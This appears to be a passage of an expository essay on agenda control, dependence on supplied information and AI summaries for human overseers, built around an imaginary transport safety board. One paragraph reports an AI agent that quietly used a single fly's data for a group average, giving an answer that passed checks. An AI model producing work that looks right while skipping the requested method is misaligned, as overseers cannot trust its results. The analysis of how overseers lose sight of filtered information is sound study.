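# Bodies that prepare decisions for others: agenda control, dependence on supplied information, and AI summaries for human overseers

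## How preparing a decision can shape it

Parliaments, courts, company boards and regulators have the formal power to decide, but they seldom prepare their own decisions. Clerks, secretariats, committees and outside advisers draw up the agenda, draft the options and gather the facts, and organisations have recently begun to give some of this work to AI systems. Political scientists, lawyers and economists have long asked how much control over a decision passes to whoever prepares it.

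An imaginary safety board illustrates the problem. It oversees a few dozen transport operators, which send it 10,000 incident reports a year. Its members have time to read 200. A permanent staff picks the 200, writes the meeting papers and attends without a vote. The board is the deciding body, specifically an oversight body, because its task is to watch and correct someone else's conduct. The operators are the overseen party, and the staff is the intermediary. The staff has no formal say over whether to fine an operator or ground a fleet, but the members learn about the other 98 per cent of incidents only from the staff, if at all.

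### Why the board has a staff

*Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) gives reasons to doubt that members who read more would depend less on those who prepare their decisions. American law requires agencies to "consider" everything that outsiders submit on a proposed rule and sets almost no limit on how much they may submit. Parties with money and technical staff can therefore submit so much that they exhaust both the agency and their poorer rivals, and the regulation comes to favour whoever is still taking part. Wagner calls this "information capture" and holds that it can happen even where officials are determined to resist and nobody is trying to manipulate them. A safety board with no staff would be in much the same position. It would read only some of the reports it received, and the operator with the largest compliance department would have some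 influence over which ones.

Decision-makers may lack expertise as well as attention. A member trained as a lawyer may read a metallurgist's report twice and still not know whether the crack it describes matters. Engstrom (2013), in *Corralling Capture*, an essay on how industries influence their regulators, asks anyone who distrusts a delegation to name the alternative, and points out that the congressional subcommittees and courts that might take over an agency's work have similar weaknesses. Abolishing an intermediary may only produce another. Niu (2026) recounts in *The Chancellor Trap* that the Hongwu Emperor of China abolished the post of chief minister in 1380 to gather all executive power to himself. He could not process the written reports from the provinces alone, and a Grand Secretariat developed to draft his replies.

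### Influence without a vote

The board's staff can affect the outcome by keeping an item off the agenda, setting the order of items, drafting the options, selecting the evidence and summarising it. Members could notice some of these much more easily than others.

Keeping an item off the agenda leaves the least trace. If the staff never schedules a discussion of exhausted maintenance crews, no member votes the subject down, so the minutes record no defeat. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) criticized colleagues who looked for power only where people openly took decisions, and used the term "nondecision-making" for confining decisions to "safe" issues. The board might notice the gap if a trade union wrote to it or a newspaper ran the story, but it could not notice a subject that nobody outside had raised, and the gap alone would not tell it who was responsible. *Nondecisions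 and Power* (1975) objected that the term fails to separate issues that someone covertly suppresses from issues that a more general bias shuts out. The agenda would look the same whether the staff had deliberately left out fatigue or shared an industry-wide habit of filing such cases under "human error".

Members can, by contrast, see the order of business. They know that fatigue came ninth, at ten to five, but not how the meeting would have gone under another order. This matters most when they choose among three or more options by successive votes, because the sequence alone can then decide the winner. Timing has a similar effect. Niu describes the Commissioners for Privy Affairs of the Tang dynasty, court eunuchs who began as messengers and gradually gained the authority to advance some reports to the emperor and hold back others. They had little need to forge anything, because a report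 of famine that arrived after the emperor had approved a military campaign could not affect his approval. The safety board could easily guard against such delays by requiring a date of receipt on every report, which would expose them, at least if someone other than the staff stamped it.

Suppose next that the staff responds to a run of brake failures by drafting two options for the board, a warning letter and the grounding of the entire fleet. The members can't see which other options the staff considered and discarded, though if they know the trade well they may think of a third, such as inspecting one type of brake. The staff may also shape the default outcome, which is what happens if the board rejects the proposal before it. If rejecting a weak measure means having none until the next quarterly meeting, members who want a strong one may vote for the weak one.

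Drafting also changes how much effort each answer takes. Under the Ming procedure, the secretaries attached a slip with a proposed reply to each report, and the emperor could approve it or write his own in vermilion ink. Approving took one brushstroke, while refusing meant working the matter out again, and Niu concludes that the draft in effect became the decision. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, finds an earlier influence in the categories used to describe a case. Before anyone makes a final decision, an AI system may already have turned need into a predicted cost and risk into a probability. Similarly, if a staff graded incidents by repair cost, the failure of a cheap part would look minor even if it could kill someone, and the members would see the grades but might not ask what they measured.

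The example mainly shows the power of filtering, or selecting the evidence. The members may confirm that all 200 reports are genuine and accurate and still learn nothing about the other 9,800. Engstrom gives a real instance from the US Department of Justice. Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it, in what lawyers call *qui tam* suits, and the department decides case by case whether to join. By 2011 these suits numbered more than 600 a year and recovered $3 billion. Yet until Engstrom assembled the first large dataset of them, he writes, even the department's overseers in Congress had nothing like an overall view of its role. Congress could have asked about any single case, but it lacked the set of other cases it needed to judge whether that one was typical.

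Finally, members can spot some errors in a summary, such as a total that does not add up or a conclusion that conflicts with the paragraph above it, but they cannot see that the staff has dropped a qualification until someone opens the original. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a field study of how people supervise AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks with a language model), describes a case in which even the figures looked right. Biologists asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies. Instead, it used a single fly with plentiful data to represent the whole group. By luck, that fly was close to the true mean, so the answer fell within the permitted error and would have been accepted. The team found the fault only by going back over the agent's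 steps.

### Verification cost

These cases differ in how much time, skill and access a reader needs to check an account against the record behind it. Even trivial work can be hard to check. Passi and Singh report that five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to work out which two birthplaces of American presidents lie farthest apart, and that an auditor would have had to read a 7,230-word log to follow them.

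The amount of work the safety board must do depends heavily on what it checks. A member can check the summary of one report by reading that report, but checking the full selection would mean reading the remaining 9,800, which would take the members 49 years at their usual pace. Niu argues that verifying a machine's draft means repeating the work the machine was there to save, so busy officials will sign without checking. That is true of a complete check, but a partial one can take far less work. A random sample of the unread reports would reveal any large distortion in the selection, though it could miss a rare and serious incident. Sampling requires access to all the reports, however, and a board that has to ask its staff for the sample gains little because it still relies on them to choose what it sees.

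### What a language model does with the pile

An AI summariser can take over three of the staff's tasks: selecting, ordering and condensing. A language model, a program that generates text using patterns learned from a very large body of writing, can take in only a limited amount of text at one time, so designers often place a search step in front of it. In the common design that Niu describes, software converts the user's question and each document or passage into long lists of numbers (embeddings), with texts of similar meaning placed near one another. It scores each passage by the cosine of the angle between its list and the question's, then passes only the top few, say 20, to the language model, which writes the summary from them. Material can drop out at every stage. A scanned page may never enter the search index. A relevant passage may rank twenty-first because the score measures similarity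 to the question, not seriousness, so a mechanic's blunt note about a "spongy pedal" may fall below a dozen bland paragraphs on "brake performance". The model may then leave out or soften something in the passages it receives. The reader can compare the summary with the passages it cites, if it cites any, but ordinarily sees no list of what the search step rejected. Niu expects dissenting legal theories and minority accounts to suffer most from this, which is plausible, but he infers it from the design of such systems and does not measure it.

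### Dependence and capture

A deciding body is dependent on an intermediary when it lacks the resources or access to check what the intermediary tells it. The board would therefore be dependent on even the most scrupulous staff. Capture is a lasting shift of the body's decisions away from its mandate and towards the wishes of the intermediary or the overseen party. Either can occur without the other. Members who read all 10,000 reports might still come to see safety as the operators see it. Some scholars call this process "cognitive" or "cultural" capture, and Engstrom finds it hard to tell apart from the ordinary success of an idea. Hempling (2014), in *Regulatory Capture*, also distinguishes capture from outright control and from bribery and threats, which he classes as corruption.

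The standard academic definition is narrower. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, count regulation as captured only when it is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's interest, and only when the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. They ask for three kinds of proof: an account of the public interest that someone could in principle refute, a shift of policy away from that interest and towards the industry's, and industry action effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. They concede that requiring intent will make scholars miss some cases, but accept this because they think false alarms are more common. The requirement is sensible for assigning blame, but it fits less well where the distortion comes from the sheer volume of information, as in Wagner's account, or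 from a ranking formula. In those cases it is more useful to ask whether the decisions shifted.

Saying that influence has moved a regulator's decisions requires a benchmark to measure from. In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the statutes that a legislature has passed, and treats capture as a matter of degree. For the safety board, the benchmark would be its founding act. Even with a benchmark, Engstrom observes, a claim of capture rests on a counterfactual, a judgement about what the regulator would have done without the influence. Suppose that the board's fines fall by a third in the five years after a new chief of staff arrives. The staff may have held back the worst reports, but the operators may instead have become safer, or the new members may be more lenient. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014), a chapter in the same volume, Carpenter complains that few studies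 which find agencies deciding as industry wished have ruled out such alternatives, including the possibility that the public and the industry wanted the same thing. Shapiro is less strict. In *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, Shapiro argues that an abject failure to protect the public suggests a clear case of capture if the regulated firms had considerable influence over the agency, and cites the BP oil spill. Carpenter and Moss list the same disaster among the cases where capture is plausible but unproven. Their caution seems right, but dependence makes capture harder to prove, since a board that cannot check its staff's selection also lacks the records that would show whether the selection had changed its decisions.

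To judge whether preparation shaped a decision, we need to know what the board would have decided had it read a different 200 reports. Some kinds of evidence are better suited to this than others. In a formal model, the theorist stipulates what each member wants, changes the agenda or the information, and computes both outcomes, but real members may not want those things. An experimenter randomly assigns groups to different agendas or summaries, so the groups otherwise differ only by chance, though the stakes are usually low and the members are usually strangers. Statisticians who study working institutions look for similar accidental variation, such as a judge changing clerks, and then have to argue that nothing else changed at the same time. A public inquiry can open the whole file and establish what the members never saw, but the effect of the omission remains a matter of judgement. A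 test that compares an AI summary with its source can show what a reader would miss, but it cannot show capture because it involves no decision.

The share of recommendations that a body accepts, which is the figure people quote most readily, offers no comparison either. Bachrach and Baratz explained why in 1963, using the political scientist Carl Friedrich's "rule of anticipated reactions". If a president sends Congress only the bills it will like, Congress may pass every one, but this does not show that the president has any power over Congress. Similarly, if the safety board adopts 97 of its staff's 100 recommendations, the staff may be steering the board, or it may have learned what the board wants.

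## Controlling the agenda: models and experiments

Suppose the members of the safety board have read all 10,000 incident reports and know what each of their colleagues wants. The staff can no longer mislead them, but if only the staff may put proposals to a vote, it may still obtain decisions that most members would not have chosen. Economists and political scientists call whoever holds this right the agenda setter. Agenda control is the power to decide which proposals come to a vote, in what order and against what alternative. Researchers have mostly studied it with models in which every voter is fully informed, and those models cannot represent influence through information.

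### One proposal against a default

In the simplest model, from Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), a setter makes one take-it-or-leave-it proposal, and a default outcome takes effect if the voters reject it. Suppose the board must decide how much to spend on inspections. Each member has an ideal amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it. The member whose ideal is in the middle then decides the vote, because a majority shares her preference between any two amounts.

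Suppose this member wants spending of 100, and spending falls to 60 if the proposal fails. She dislikes 60 and 140 equally, because each is 40 away from what she wants, so she prefers anything between them to the default. A setter who wants 120 can therefore propose and get it, while one who wants 200 can get 140, or slightly less to avoid a tie. The member would prefer 100, but nobody proposes it. She makes no mistake and doesn't depend on the setter for facts, yet the second setter can still move spending about 40 above what she wants.

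If the deciding voter's ideal is *v* and the default *d* lies below it, the setter can obtain at most 2*v* − *d*. When *v* is 100, a default of 90 allows 110, a default of zero allows 200, and a default of 100 leaves the setter no power. A setter who wants a large budget therefore gains from a default that everyone would hate, herself included, because voters will accept a larger budget to avoid it. The formula holds only if the voter minds a shortfall and an excess equally. If she minded an excess more, the maximum would be lower, but a worse default would still raise it. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) calls the default the "reversion point" and also considers setters who cannot predict turnout or who can hold several elections in a row.

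Oregon later changed the default while leaving school districts the right to propose budgets. Before 1987, a district whose voters rejected its operating levy often fell back to very low spending or none. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's spending, with no adjustment for inflation. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, find that the safety net sharply limited the districts' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the alternative. This is better evidence of agenda control than a large budget alone, which may only mean that voters value their schools. But the comparison is between two periods, and other things in Oregon may also have changed.

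### Majorities that go round in a circle

In the budget example, the setter cannot get past 140 because she has to satisfy a middle voter. When a decision involves several matters at once, there may be no such voter. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, give an example with four policies, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*. The setter has no vote and ranks the policies in that order, from best to worst. Three voters rank them as follows.

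| Voter | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *z* | *w* | *x* | *y* |
| 2 | *x* | *y* | *z* | *w* |
| 3 | *y* | *z* | *w* | *x* |

In a straight vote between two policies, *y* beats *z*, *x* beats *y* and *w* beats *x*, each time by two votes to one. One might expect *w* to beat *z* as well, but all three voters prefer *z*. The majority's preferences run in a circle, although no individual voter's do. (In the remaining two pairs, *y* beats *w* and *z* beats *x*.)

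Suppose *z* is the default, and the winner of each vote becomes the default for the next. If the voters consider only the current vote, the setter can propose *y*, then *x*, then *w*, and all three proposals will pass, even though every voter prefers *z* to *w*.

Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that when policies differ along two or more dimensions, such as the size of fines and the frequency of inspections, almost any set of ideal points produces such circles, and they extend over all the possible policies. Some chain of majority votes then leads from any policy to any other. A setter who chooses the chain can reach whatever outcome she likes, provided that the voters don't look ahead to later votes.

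### Voters who look ahead

Experienced legislators anticipate later votes. Suppose the setter announces the same list, *y*, *x*, *w*, and the voters reason backwards from the last vote. They see that *w* will win if *x* is the default when *w* comes up, so a vote for *x* in the second round is in effect a vote for *w*. Because a majority prefers *y* to *w*, they accept *y*, reject *x* and then reject *w*. The setter ends up with *y*, her third choice.

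A different list serves her better. If she announces *x* first and *y* second, the voters know that rejecting *x* will lead to a vote between *z* and *y*, which *y* will win. The first vote is in effect between *x* and *y*, and *x* passes, even though a majority prefers *z* to *x*. But no fixed list will get her *w*. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed in 1984 that, with far-sighted voters and an agenda announced in advance, a setter can obtain only policies that the default does not "cover". Policy *a* covers policy *b* if a majority prefers *a* to *b* and every policy that beats *a* also beats *b*. Here *z* covers *w*, because *z* beats *w* and the only policy that beats *z*, which is *y*, also beats *w*.

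McKelvey found in 1986 that under such fixed agendas the setter can achieve only policies near the default, and that the range of achievable policies shrinks towards nothing as the voters' ideals converge. This evidence suggests that an agenda setter would have little power over a board of experienced people who broadly agree.

### A setter who adapts

Shepsle and Weingast's setter has to keep to her list however the votes go. In many real bodies, a chair can see how one vote goes before she decides what to propose next. Ali and colleagues give the setter this freedom, but a setter who can always change her mind cannot bind herself to a later proposal. It is not obvious whether she gains more from the freedom than she loses by being unable to commit. With the four policies and three rounds of voting, she gets *w* from far-sighted voters after all.

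The reasoning starts from the third and last round. If *z* is still the default, only *y* can beat it, so she proposes *y*. If the default is *y*, only *x* can beat it, so she proposes *x*. If the default is *x*, both *w* and *z* would pass, and she chooses *w*.

If the default in the second round is *z*, she proposes *y*. The voters know that accepting it will lead to *x* in the last round and that rejecting it will lead to *y*. A majority prefers *x*, so *y* passes and the outcome is *x*. If the default is *y*, she proposes *x*, which will lead to *w* if it passes and to *x* if it fails. A majority prefers *w*, so *x* passes and the outcome is *w*.

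In the first round, the default is *z* and she proposes *y*. Accepting *y* will lead to *w* and rejecting it will lead to *x*, so the voters are choosing between *w* and *x*. Voters 1 and 3 prefer *w*, so they accept *y*. They then vote for *x* in the second round and for *w* in the third. Voter 1 is right to vote in the first round to replace his favourite policy, *z*, with his least favourite, *y*, because *z* would have been replaced anyway.

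All three voters would be better off if they agreed to reject everything and keep *z*. But in the last round, voters 2 and 3 would both gain by breaking the agreement and accepting *y*. If they could bind themselves to the agreement, the setter would fail. Ali and colleagues leave open how much such voting blocs would weaken her.

The result depends on a condition Ali and colleagues call manipulability, which holds if every policy other than the setter's favourite has an alternative that both she and a majority strictly prefer. In the example, *y* improves on *z*, *x* on *y* and *w* on *x*. They prove that, given enough rounds, the setter gets her favourite from every starting point if the condition holds, and that from some starting points she cannot get it if the condition fails. If the number of policies is finite and nobody is indifferent between any two, "enough" means at most one fewer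 than the number of policies.

They also show what happens when the condition fails, by altering the majority's preferences so that *x* beats both *w* and *z*, and *w* beats *y*. No option is now better than *x* for both the setter and a majority, and from a default of *z* she gets *x* however many rounds she has. She would do better if she could commit in advance to proposing *w* first and *y* second, since the voters would accept *w* to avoid *y*. But the voters know that once *w* had failed she would rather propose *x*, so her threat to propose *y* is not credible.

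The inspection budget is one of these restrictive choices. No majority will let the setter raise an amount that already lies between the middle voter's ideal and her own, so a setter who wants 200 is still held to 140 after ten rounds. With three or more dimensions, however, manipulability holds for almost every arrangement of ideal points, at least if people judge policies by their distance from an ideal. A setter who is stuck on the budget can therefore gain by tying it to other questions, even ones already settled to her liking. Adding money that she can shift between members has the same effect. If the choice is how to divide a fixed sum, she can take all of it in three rounds under any rule that requires no more than a two-thirds majority. This is because in each round she can take everything from the voters whose support she does not need, who make up at least a third of all voters.

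The setter still gets her way even if the voters' ideals lie close together and far from her own, whereas McKelvey's 1986 result would have kept her near the default. It is hard to think of a real assembly that behaves like this. Ali and colleagues cite findings that the chairs of congressional committees have disproportionate influence on policy, and that interest groups give more money to legislators with procedural authority. Both findings fit the theory, but disproportionate influence is much weaker than dictatorial power. The theorem is better read as an account of how much someone could gain from a monopoly over proposals if she could use it without restraint.

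### Why a deadline helps the setter

A setter with unlimited time does worse than one with three rounds, though one might expect her to do at least as well. Daniel Diermeier and Pohan Fong in 2011, and Vincent Anesi and Daniel Seidmann in 2014, analysed bargaining with no fixed last round. In Anesi and Seidmann's version, bargaining stops only when the setter proposes to keep the current default or the voters reject a proposal. Ali and colleagues apply these rules to the four policies and find that from *z* the setter can get no further than *y*.

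The reason is that without a last round, *x* can never be the final outcome, because the setter would always go on to replace it with *w*. Voters who have reached *y* therefore treat *x* and *w* as equivalent, and since a majority prefers *y* to *w*, they refuse both. With a known last round, *x* can stand because no time is left to change it. Rejecting *y* at the start would therefore have led to *x*, and voters 1 and 3 accepted the path to *w* to avoid that.

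Starting from *z*, the setter gets *y* with one round, *x* with two, and *w* with three or more, but only *y* if the process has no end. Ali and colleagues infer that she may benefit from creating a deadline where none exists, either by stirring up a sense of crisis or by tying the question to something with a date, such as a limit on government borrowing. The voters need not know the deadline at the start, as long as they learn it while enough rounds remain. A member of the safety board might therefore reasonably ask why a matter has to be settled by the end of the quarter and who says it does.

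### The flying club

Michael Levine and Charles Plott tried out agenda control on a group they belonged to, a large flying club. Its members were to meet once and decide by majority vote how many aircraft the club should have, and of which types. According to *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine 1978), earlier discussions had reduced hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, and members had strong and divided opinions about those that remained. Levine and Plott had their own preferences and an opportunity to shape the agenda.

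A few hundred fleets are too many to vote on pair by pair, so the agenda has to sort them into groups and let members eliminate a whole group with each vote. Levine and Plott (1975) claim in *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions* that this grouping is a major influence on what a body chooses, and that its effect is regular enough to model mathematically.

An invented club of nine members choosing planes for its fleet shows how a chair can change the result by grouping the options differently, even with questions that sound neutral. Four members want only small planes, three want a mixture and two want only large ones. Those who want a single type have the mixture as their second choice, and those who want the mixture prefer small planes to large. In a straight vote, the mixture would beat small planes by five to four and large planes by seven to two. Assume that each member supports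 whichever group contains his favourite. If the chair first asks whether the fleet should have one type of plane or two, six members say one, which eliminates the mixture, and small planes win the next vote. If she first asks whether the fleet should include any large planes, five say yes, and the mixture wins the next vote.

The real club was to meet only once, so its decision could not show how the same members would have voted under a different agenda. Levine and Plott also ran several series of laboratory experiments and concluded that "within a range of circumstances" it appears possible to control a group's decision through the agenda alone. They said they did not yet know the boundaries of that range or the exact principles behind the influence. Their claim is much more guarded than McKelvey's theorem might suggest, and more useful because it is based on votes the experimenters observed.

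The club also shows that the outcome can be influenced before the first vote. Levine and Plott (1977), in *Agenda Influence and its Implications*, note that groups often narrow their options before voting, through committee reports, by common consent or by leaving it to the chairman. Members who accept the shortened list as a convenience may have given up the option they would have preferred.

### Chairs who choose only the order

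A chair may control only the order in which proposals are voted on. *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions* (Fischbacher and Schudy, 2020) reports an experiment in which this power should make no difference if members are selfish. Three people vote in sequence on three separate proposals. Each proposal gives six points to one member and takes two from each of the others, so everybody gains two points if all three pass. But a selfish member has no reason to support someone else's proposal in the last vote, because nobody can return the favor afterward. Members who expect this have no reason to support others' proposals in the earlier votes either, so all three proposals should fail in any order.

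Fischbacher and Schudy ran sessions at the University of Konstanz in 2008 and 2009 and used data from 225 participants. In some sessions a randomly chosen member acted as chair and set the order, and in others a computer set it at random. They also varied whether members could see how others had voted. Participants voted on the three proposals in each of 12 periods, and the experimenters reshuffled the groups between periods so that nobody could build a reputation. They allowed no communication, so any exchange of favours had to rest on trust.

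Members exchanged favours anyway, and early proposals benefited. With a chair and an open ballot, members voted for a proposal that reduced their own points 75 per cent of the time when it came first, 51 per cent when it came second and 28 per cent when it came last. With a chair and a secret ballot, the figures were 45, 32 and 20 per cent. The pattern was much the same when the computer chose the order. When the first proposal comes up, the other two members can still hope for something from its proposer in return, but by the last proposal only gratitude gives them a reason to support it.

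Most chairs understood this. They put their own proposal first in 61 per cent of cases, second in 31 per cent and last in 8 per cent, and they chose first place more often as the session went on. The other members' reactions depended on their own place in the order. Under a secret ballot, the member in last place supported the first proposal 19 per cent of the time if it was the chair's and 48 per cent if it was another member's. Under an open ballot the gap narrowed to 60 against 76 per cent, presumably because the chair could see who had voted against her. But members in second place were more willing to support a chair's proposal than another member's.

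On balance, chairs who went first received about as much support as members whom the computer had put first, and the difference was not statistically significant. Their advantage therefore came from going first rather than from being chair, though chairs could choose to go first. They were not entirely ruthless, since under the secret ballot chairs whose own proposals had passed were more likely than other members to support later ones. Open voting, which reformers often recommend as a check on those in charge, increased vote trading and with it the value of going first. This did not harm the group, because Fischbacher and Schudy had set the points so that each successful proposal raised the total. They warn that open voting could equally encourage trades that leave a group worse off.

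The experiment's 225 participants interacted in 13 separate pools, three or four for each version of the experiment, so there were fewer independent observations than participants. The chairs also got their role by lot and had to choose an order. A chair who visibly changed an existing order, or who had schemed to get the job, might meet more resistance, and Fischbacher and Schudy suggest testing this.

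### When members can make their own proposals

In the formal models, most of the setter's power comes from a monopoly over proposals. If any member of the safety board could move to amend 140 to 100, the amendment would pass and the default of 60 would no longer matter. The four-policy result also depends on the monopoly. Both *y* and *z* beat *w*, and each of the three voters prefers at least one of them to *w*, so *w* could not be the outcome if any voter, instead of the setter, could make the last proposal. Rosenthal himself writes in *The Setter Model* (Rosenthal, 2012) that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. He points out that to predict a result, one has to specify what the setter and the voters want, what the rules allow, whether the voters look ahead and what everyone knows.

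Many deciding bodies can formally set their own agendas. The safety board could adopt a rule that any two members may add an item or table an amendment, and it could dismiss a chief of staff who kept frustrating the majority. The models include neither remedy, so they cannot be used to estimate how much of the setter's power would survive if members had these remedies but seldom used them. Using them takes work, since a member who wants 100 instead of 140 must cost the alternative, draft it and find a seconder before the meeting, while the staff's version is already in the papers. Some assemblies have left such drafting almost entirely to a committee, as the Scottish Parliament did for long periods with its Lords of the Articles.

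A right to propose amendments may protect members little more than having no such right if using it takes too much effort. But under Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions, a staff that expects an amendment may propose what the members want, so that nobody has to move one. To distinguish these possibilities, an experimenter would have to let members propose alternatives and vary how much effort it took. Fischbacher and Schudy's participants could only vote yes or no on a fixed set of proposals.

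## Controlling the information: models and experiments

Suppose now that any member of the safety board can propose or amend anything but relies on someone else for the facts. In most economic models of this situation, she is fully rational. She knows what her adviser wants and allows for it, so nobody can mislead her on average. An adviser can still leave her with much vaguer information than it has, and a party that chooses which tests to run can win her approval for twice as many projects as deserve it without lying.

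### An adviser whose word cannot be checked

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses an adviser who knows a fact, wants a somewhat different decision from the listener's and can say anything without penalty, which theorists call "cheap talk". Suppose a board's staff knows how dangerous a fault is, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The board wants its response to match the danger, so a fault of 0.4 should get a response of 0.4, but the staff always wants a response 0.1 higher. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the response and the one it wanted.

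The staff can't credibly report an exact figure. If the board believed every figure, the staff would report 0.5 for a fault of 0.4. The board would expect this and subtract 0.1, and the staff would then add 0.2 instead of 0.1.

A vaguer report can. Let the staff say only "minor" or "serious", with the dividing line at *c*. On hearing "minor", the board knows that the danger lies between 0 and *c*, so it responds with the middle of that range, *c*/2. On hearing "serious", it responds with (1 + *c*)/2. The staff will use the words honestly only if it is indifferent between them when the danger is exactly *c*. It then wants a response of *c* + 0.1, which must lie halfway between the two responses on offer:

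*c* + 0.1 = (1 + 2*c*)/4

This gives *c* = 0.3, and the board responds with either 0.15 or 0.65. For a fault of 0.3, the staff wants 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. It prefers 0.15 for less dangerous faults and 0.65 for more dangerous ones, so it has no reason to lie. Because the staff likes to exaggerate, "serious" has to cover more than two-thirds of all faults, while "minor" is fairly precise.

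A third word would not help. Each range has to be longer than the one below it by four times the gap between the two sides' aims, which is 0.4 here, so three ranges would need a scale of more than 1.2. For a gap of *b*, the line between two words falls at 0.5 − 2*b*, which reaches zero when the gap is 0.25. At that gap or any larger one, the board can believe nothing the staff says, although both still want stronger responses to worse faults. Crawford and Sobel proved that the adviser in their model always, in effect, reports only the range in which the fact lies. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected errors in the proof, but the theorem still holds.

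The board gains from listening to the staff. If it ignored them, it would respond to every fault with 0.5, and its average squared error would be 1/12, or about 0.083. With two words the error falls to 0.031. The board still loses precision because it depends on the staff for information, but its average response remains 0.5, which is also the average danger, so the staff has not shifted its decisions upwards on average.

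The staff's habit of exaggerating also hurts the staff. Its average loss is 0.041, but would be only 0.01 if it could commit to telling the truth. Crawford and Sobel show, under some further assumptions, that both sides prefer the pattern with the most ranges before the adviser learns the fact. Under the same assumptions, the listener does better in that pattern as the two sides' preferences become more alike.

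The board could do better still by letting the staff decide. Every response would then be 0.1 too high, for a loss of 0.01, which is a third of what the board loses by listening sceptically. The board would accept a permanent bias in exchange for decisions that use everything the staff know. Delegating is worthwhile only if the gap really is 0.1, and a board that has stopped making its own judgements would find it hard to notice the gap widening.

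In this model the adviser already knows the fact. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei, 2015) considers an adviser who has to spend time or resources to learn it and can choose to learn less. She has no reason to research detail that the listener wouldn't believe, so she reports everything she knows, and her report is vague because her research was. A board that searched her files for suppressed findings would find none.

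### An adviser who leans the same way

The political scientist Randall Calvert argued in 1985 that a biased adviser can be more useful than a neutral one. Advice often reduces a complicated file to a yes or a no, and it is worth having only if it might change the board's decision.

Imagine 100 new brake designs, of which 80 are safe. The board can't tell which, so without advice it approves them all and makes 20 mistakes. The technical evidence is favourable for 32 of the safe designs, unfavourable for 8 of the unsafe ones, and mixed for the other 60, of which 48 are safe. An adviser sees the evidence but tells the board only "approve" or "reject".

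An enthusiast for new designs recommends rejecting only the 8 with damning evidence. If even he opposes a design, the board can be sure it is bad, so it follows his advice and its mistakes fall to 12. A sceptic recommends rejecting everything except the 32 clean designs. But 48 of the 68 designs she opposes are safe, so the board does better to approve them anyway, and her advice changes nothing. Even a neutral adviser who tosses a coin over the mixed files does not help, because 24 of the 38 designs he opposes are safe and the board again does better to approve them.

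The board leans towards approval and learns most from the enthusiast, an adviser who leans even further that way. He recommends approval in 92 cases out of 100, and the board never overrules him. An outsider could take this for rubber-stamping, but the board avoids a mistake each of the eight times he advises refusal. The same reasoning might justify a judge in hiring like-minded law clerks.

The example depends heavily on how little the adviser may say. If all three advisers passed on the grade of the evidence, they would be equally useful. The example also assumes that they say plainly what they would do themselves. A shrewder sceptic would notice that the board ignored her and object only to the worst designs. The board also has to know which way its adviser leans. If it mistook the sceptic for an enthusiast, it would reject 48 safe designs on her advice.

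### Choosing the test

An interested party with no private knowledge can still gain by deciding what everyone will find out. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, illustrate this with a prosecutor and a judge who both initially think a defendant is 30 per cent likely to be guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, while the prosecutor wants a conviction either way. The prosecutor chooses what investigation to run, and the judge sees the results.

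The same arithmetic applies to the safety board. An operator wants approval for 100 brake systems, of which 30 are safe, but nobody yet knows which. The board approves a system if it is at least 50 per cent likely to be safe, so without a test it approves none. A perfect test would lead to 30 approvals. The operator instead designs a test that all 30 safe systems pass, along with 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. A system that passes is then exactly 50 per cent likely to be safe, so the board approves all 60 that pass.

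The operator has published the design and every result, and the board has drawn the correct conclusion from each result, but its decisions are no more accurate than they would have been without the test. It would have rejected every system and been right about the 70 unsafe ones. With the test, it is also right about 70, made up of the 30 safe systems it approves and the 40 unsafe ones it rejects. It now knows for certain that those 40 are unsafe, but it would have rejected them anyway. The test changes its decisions only on the other 60 systems, which it now approves, as the operator wanted.

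A stricter standard would improve the test. If the board demanded 80 per cent confidence, the operator could let at most 7 unsafe systems through with the 30 safe ones, and the board would be right 93 times in 100. But the board would get this benefit only if it kept to the standard. If its real threshold were 50 per cent, it would want to approve systems that were 70 per cent likely to be safe, and an operator who foresaw this would design the weaker test.

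The operator also has to know the board's standard. If it designed its test for a board that wanted 50 per cent and the members actually wanted 55, none of the 60 passes would convince them. Robertson finds something similar when the judge in the courtroom story is loss-averse, meaning that she minds a loss more than she values an equal gain. The prosecutor can profit even if she is highly loss-averse, but he cannot persuade her if he underestimates how loss-averse she is.

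Everything so far assumes that the operator cannot tamper with the results. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* relaxes this assumption by letting the interested party itself write the official report with some known probability. The reader cannot tell when this has happened. In the brake example, suppose the operator can turn one failure in five into a pass. It can then commission a stricter test that only 20 unsafe systems pass, convert 10 of the 50 failures, and end up with the same 60 approvals. The board is no worse off because it expected the tampering. But if the operator could convert more than three failures in seven, even a perfect test would leave over 30 unsafe systems with a pass. The board would then approve nothing, so the operator would be better off with less power to cheat.

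### What silence reveals

A staff member who cannot forge a document may still be able to withhold it. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theoretical work on direct communication into two traditions. One studies cheap talk. The other, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began in separate papers in 1981, assumes that people can withhold facts but not falsify them. This assumption gives the listener far more power than cheap talk does.

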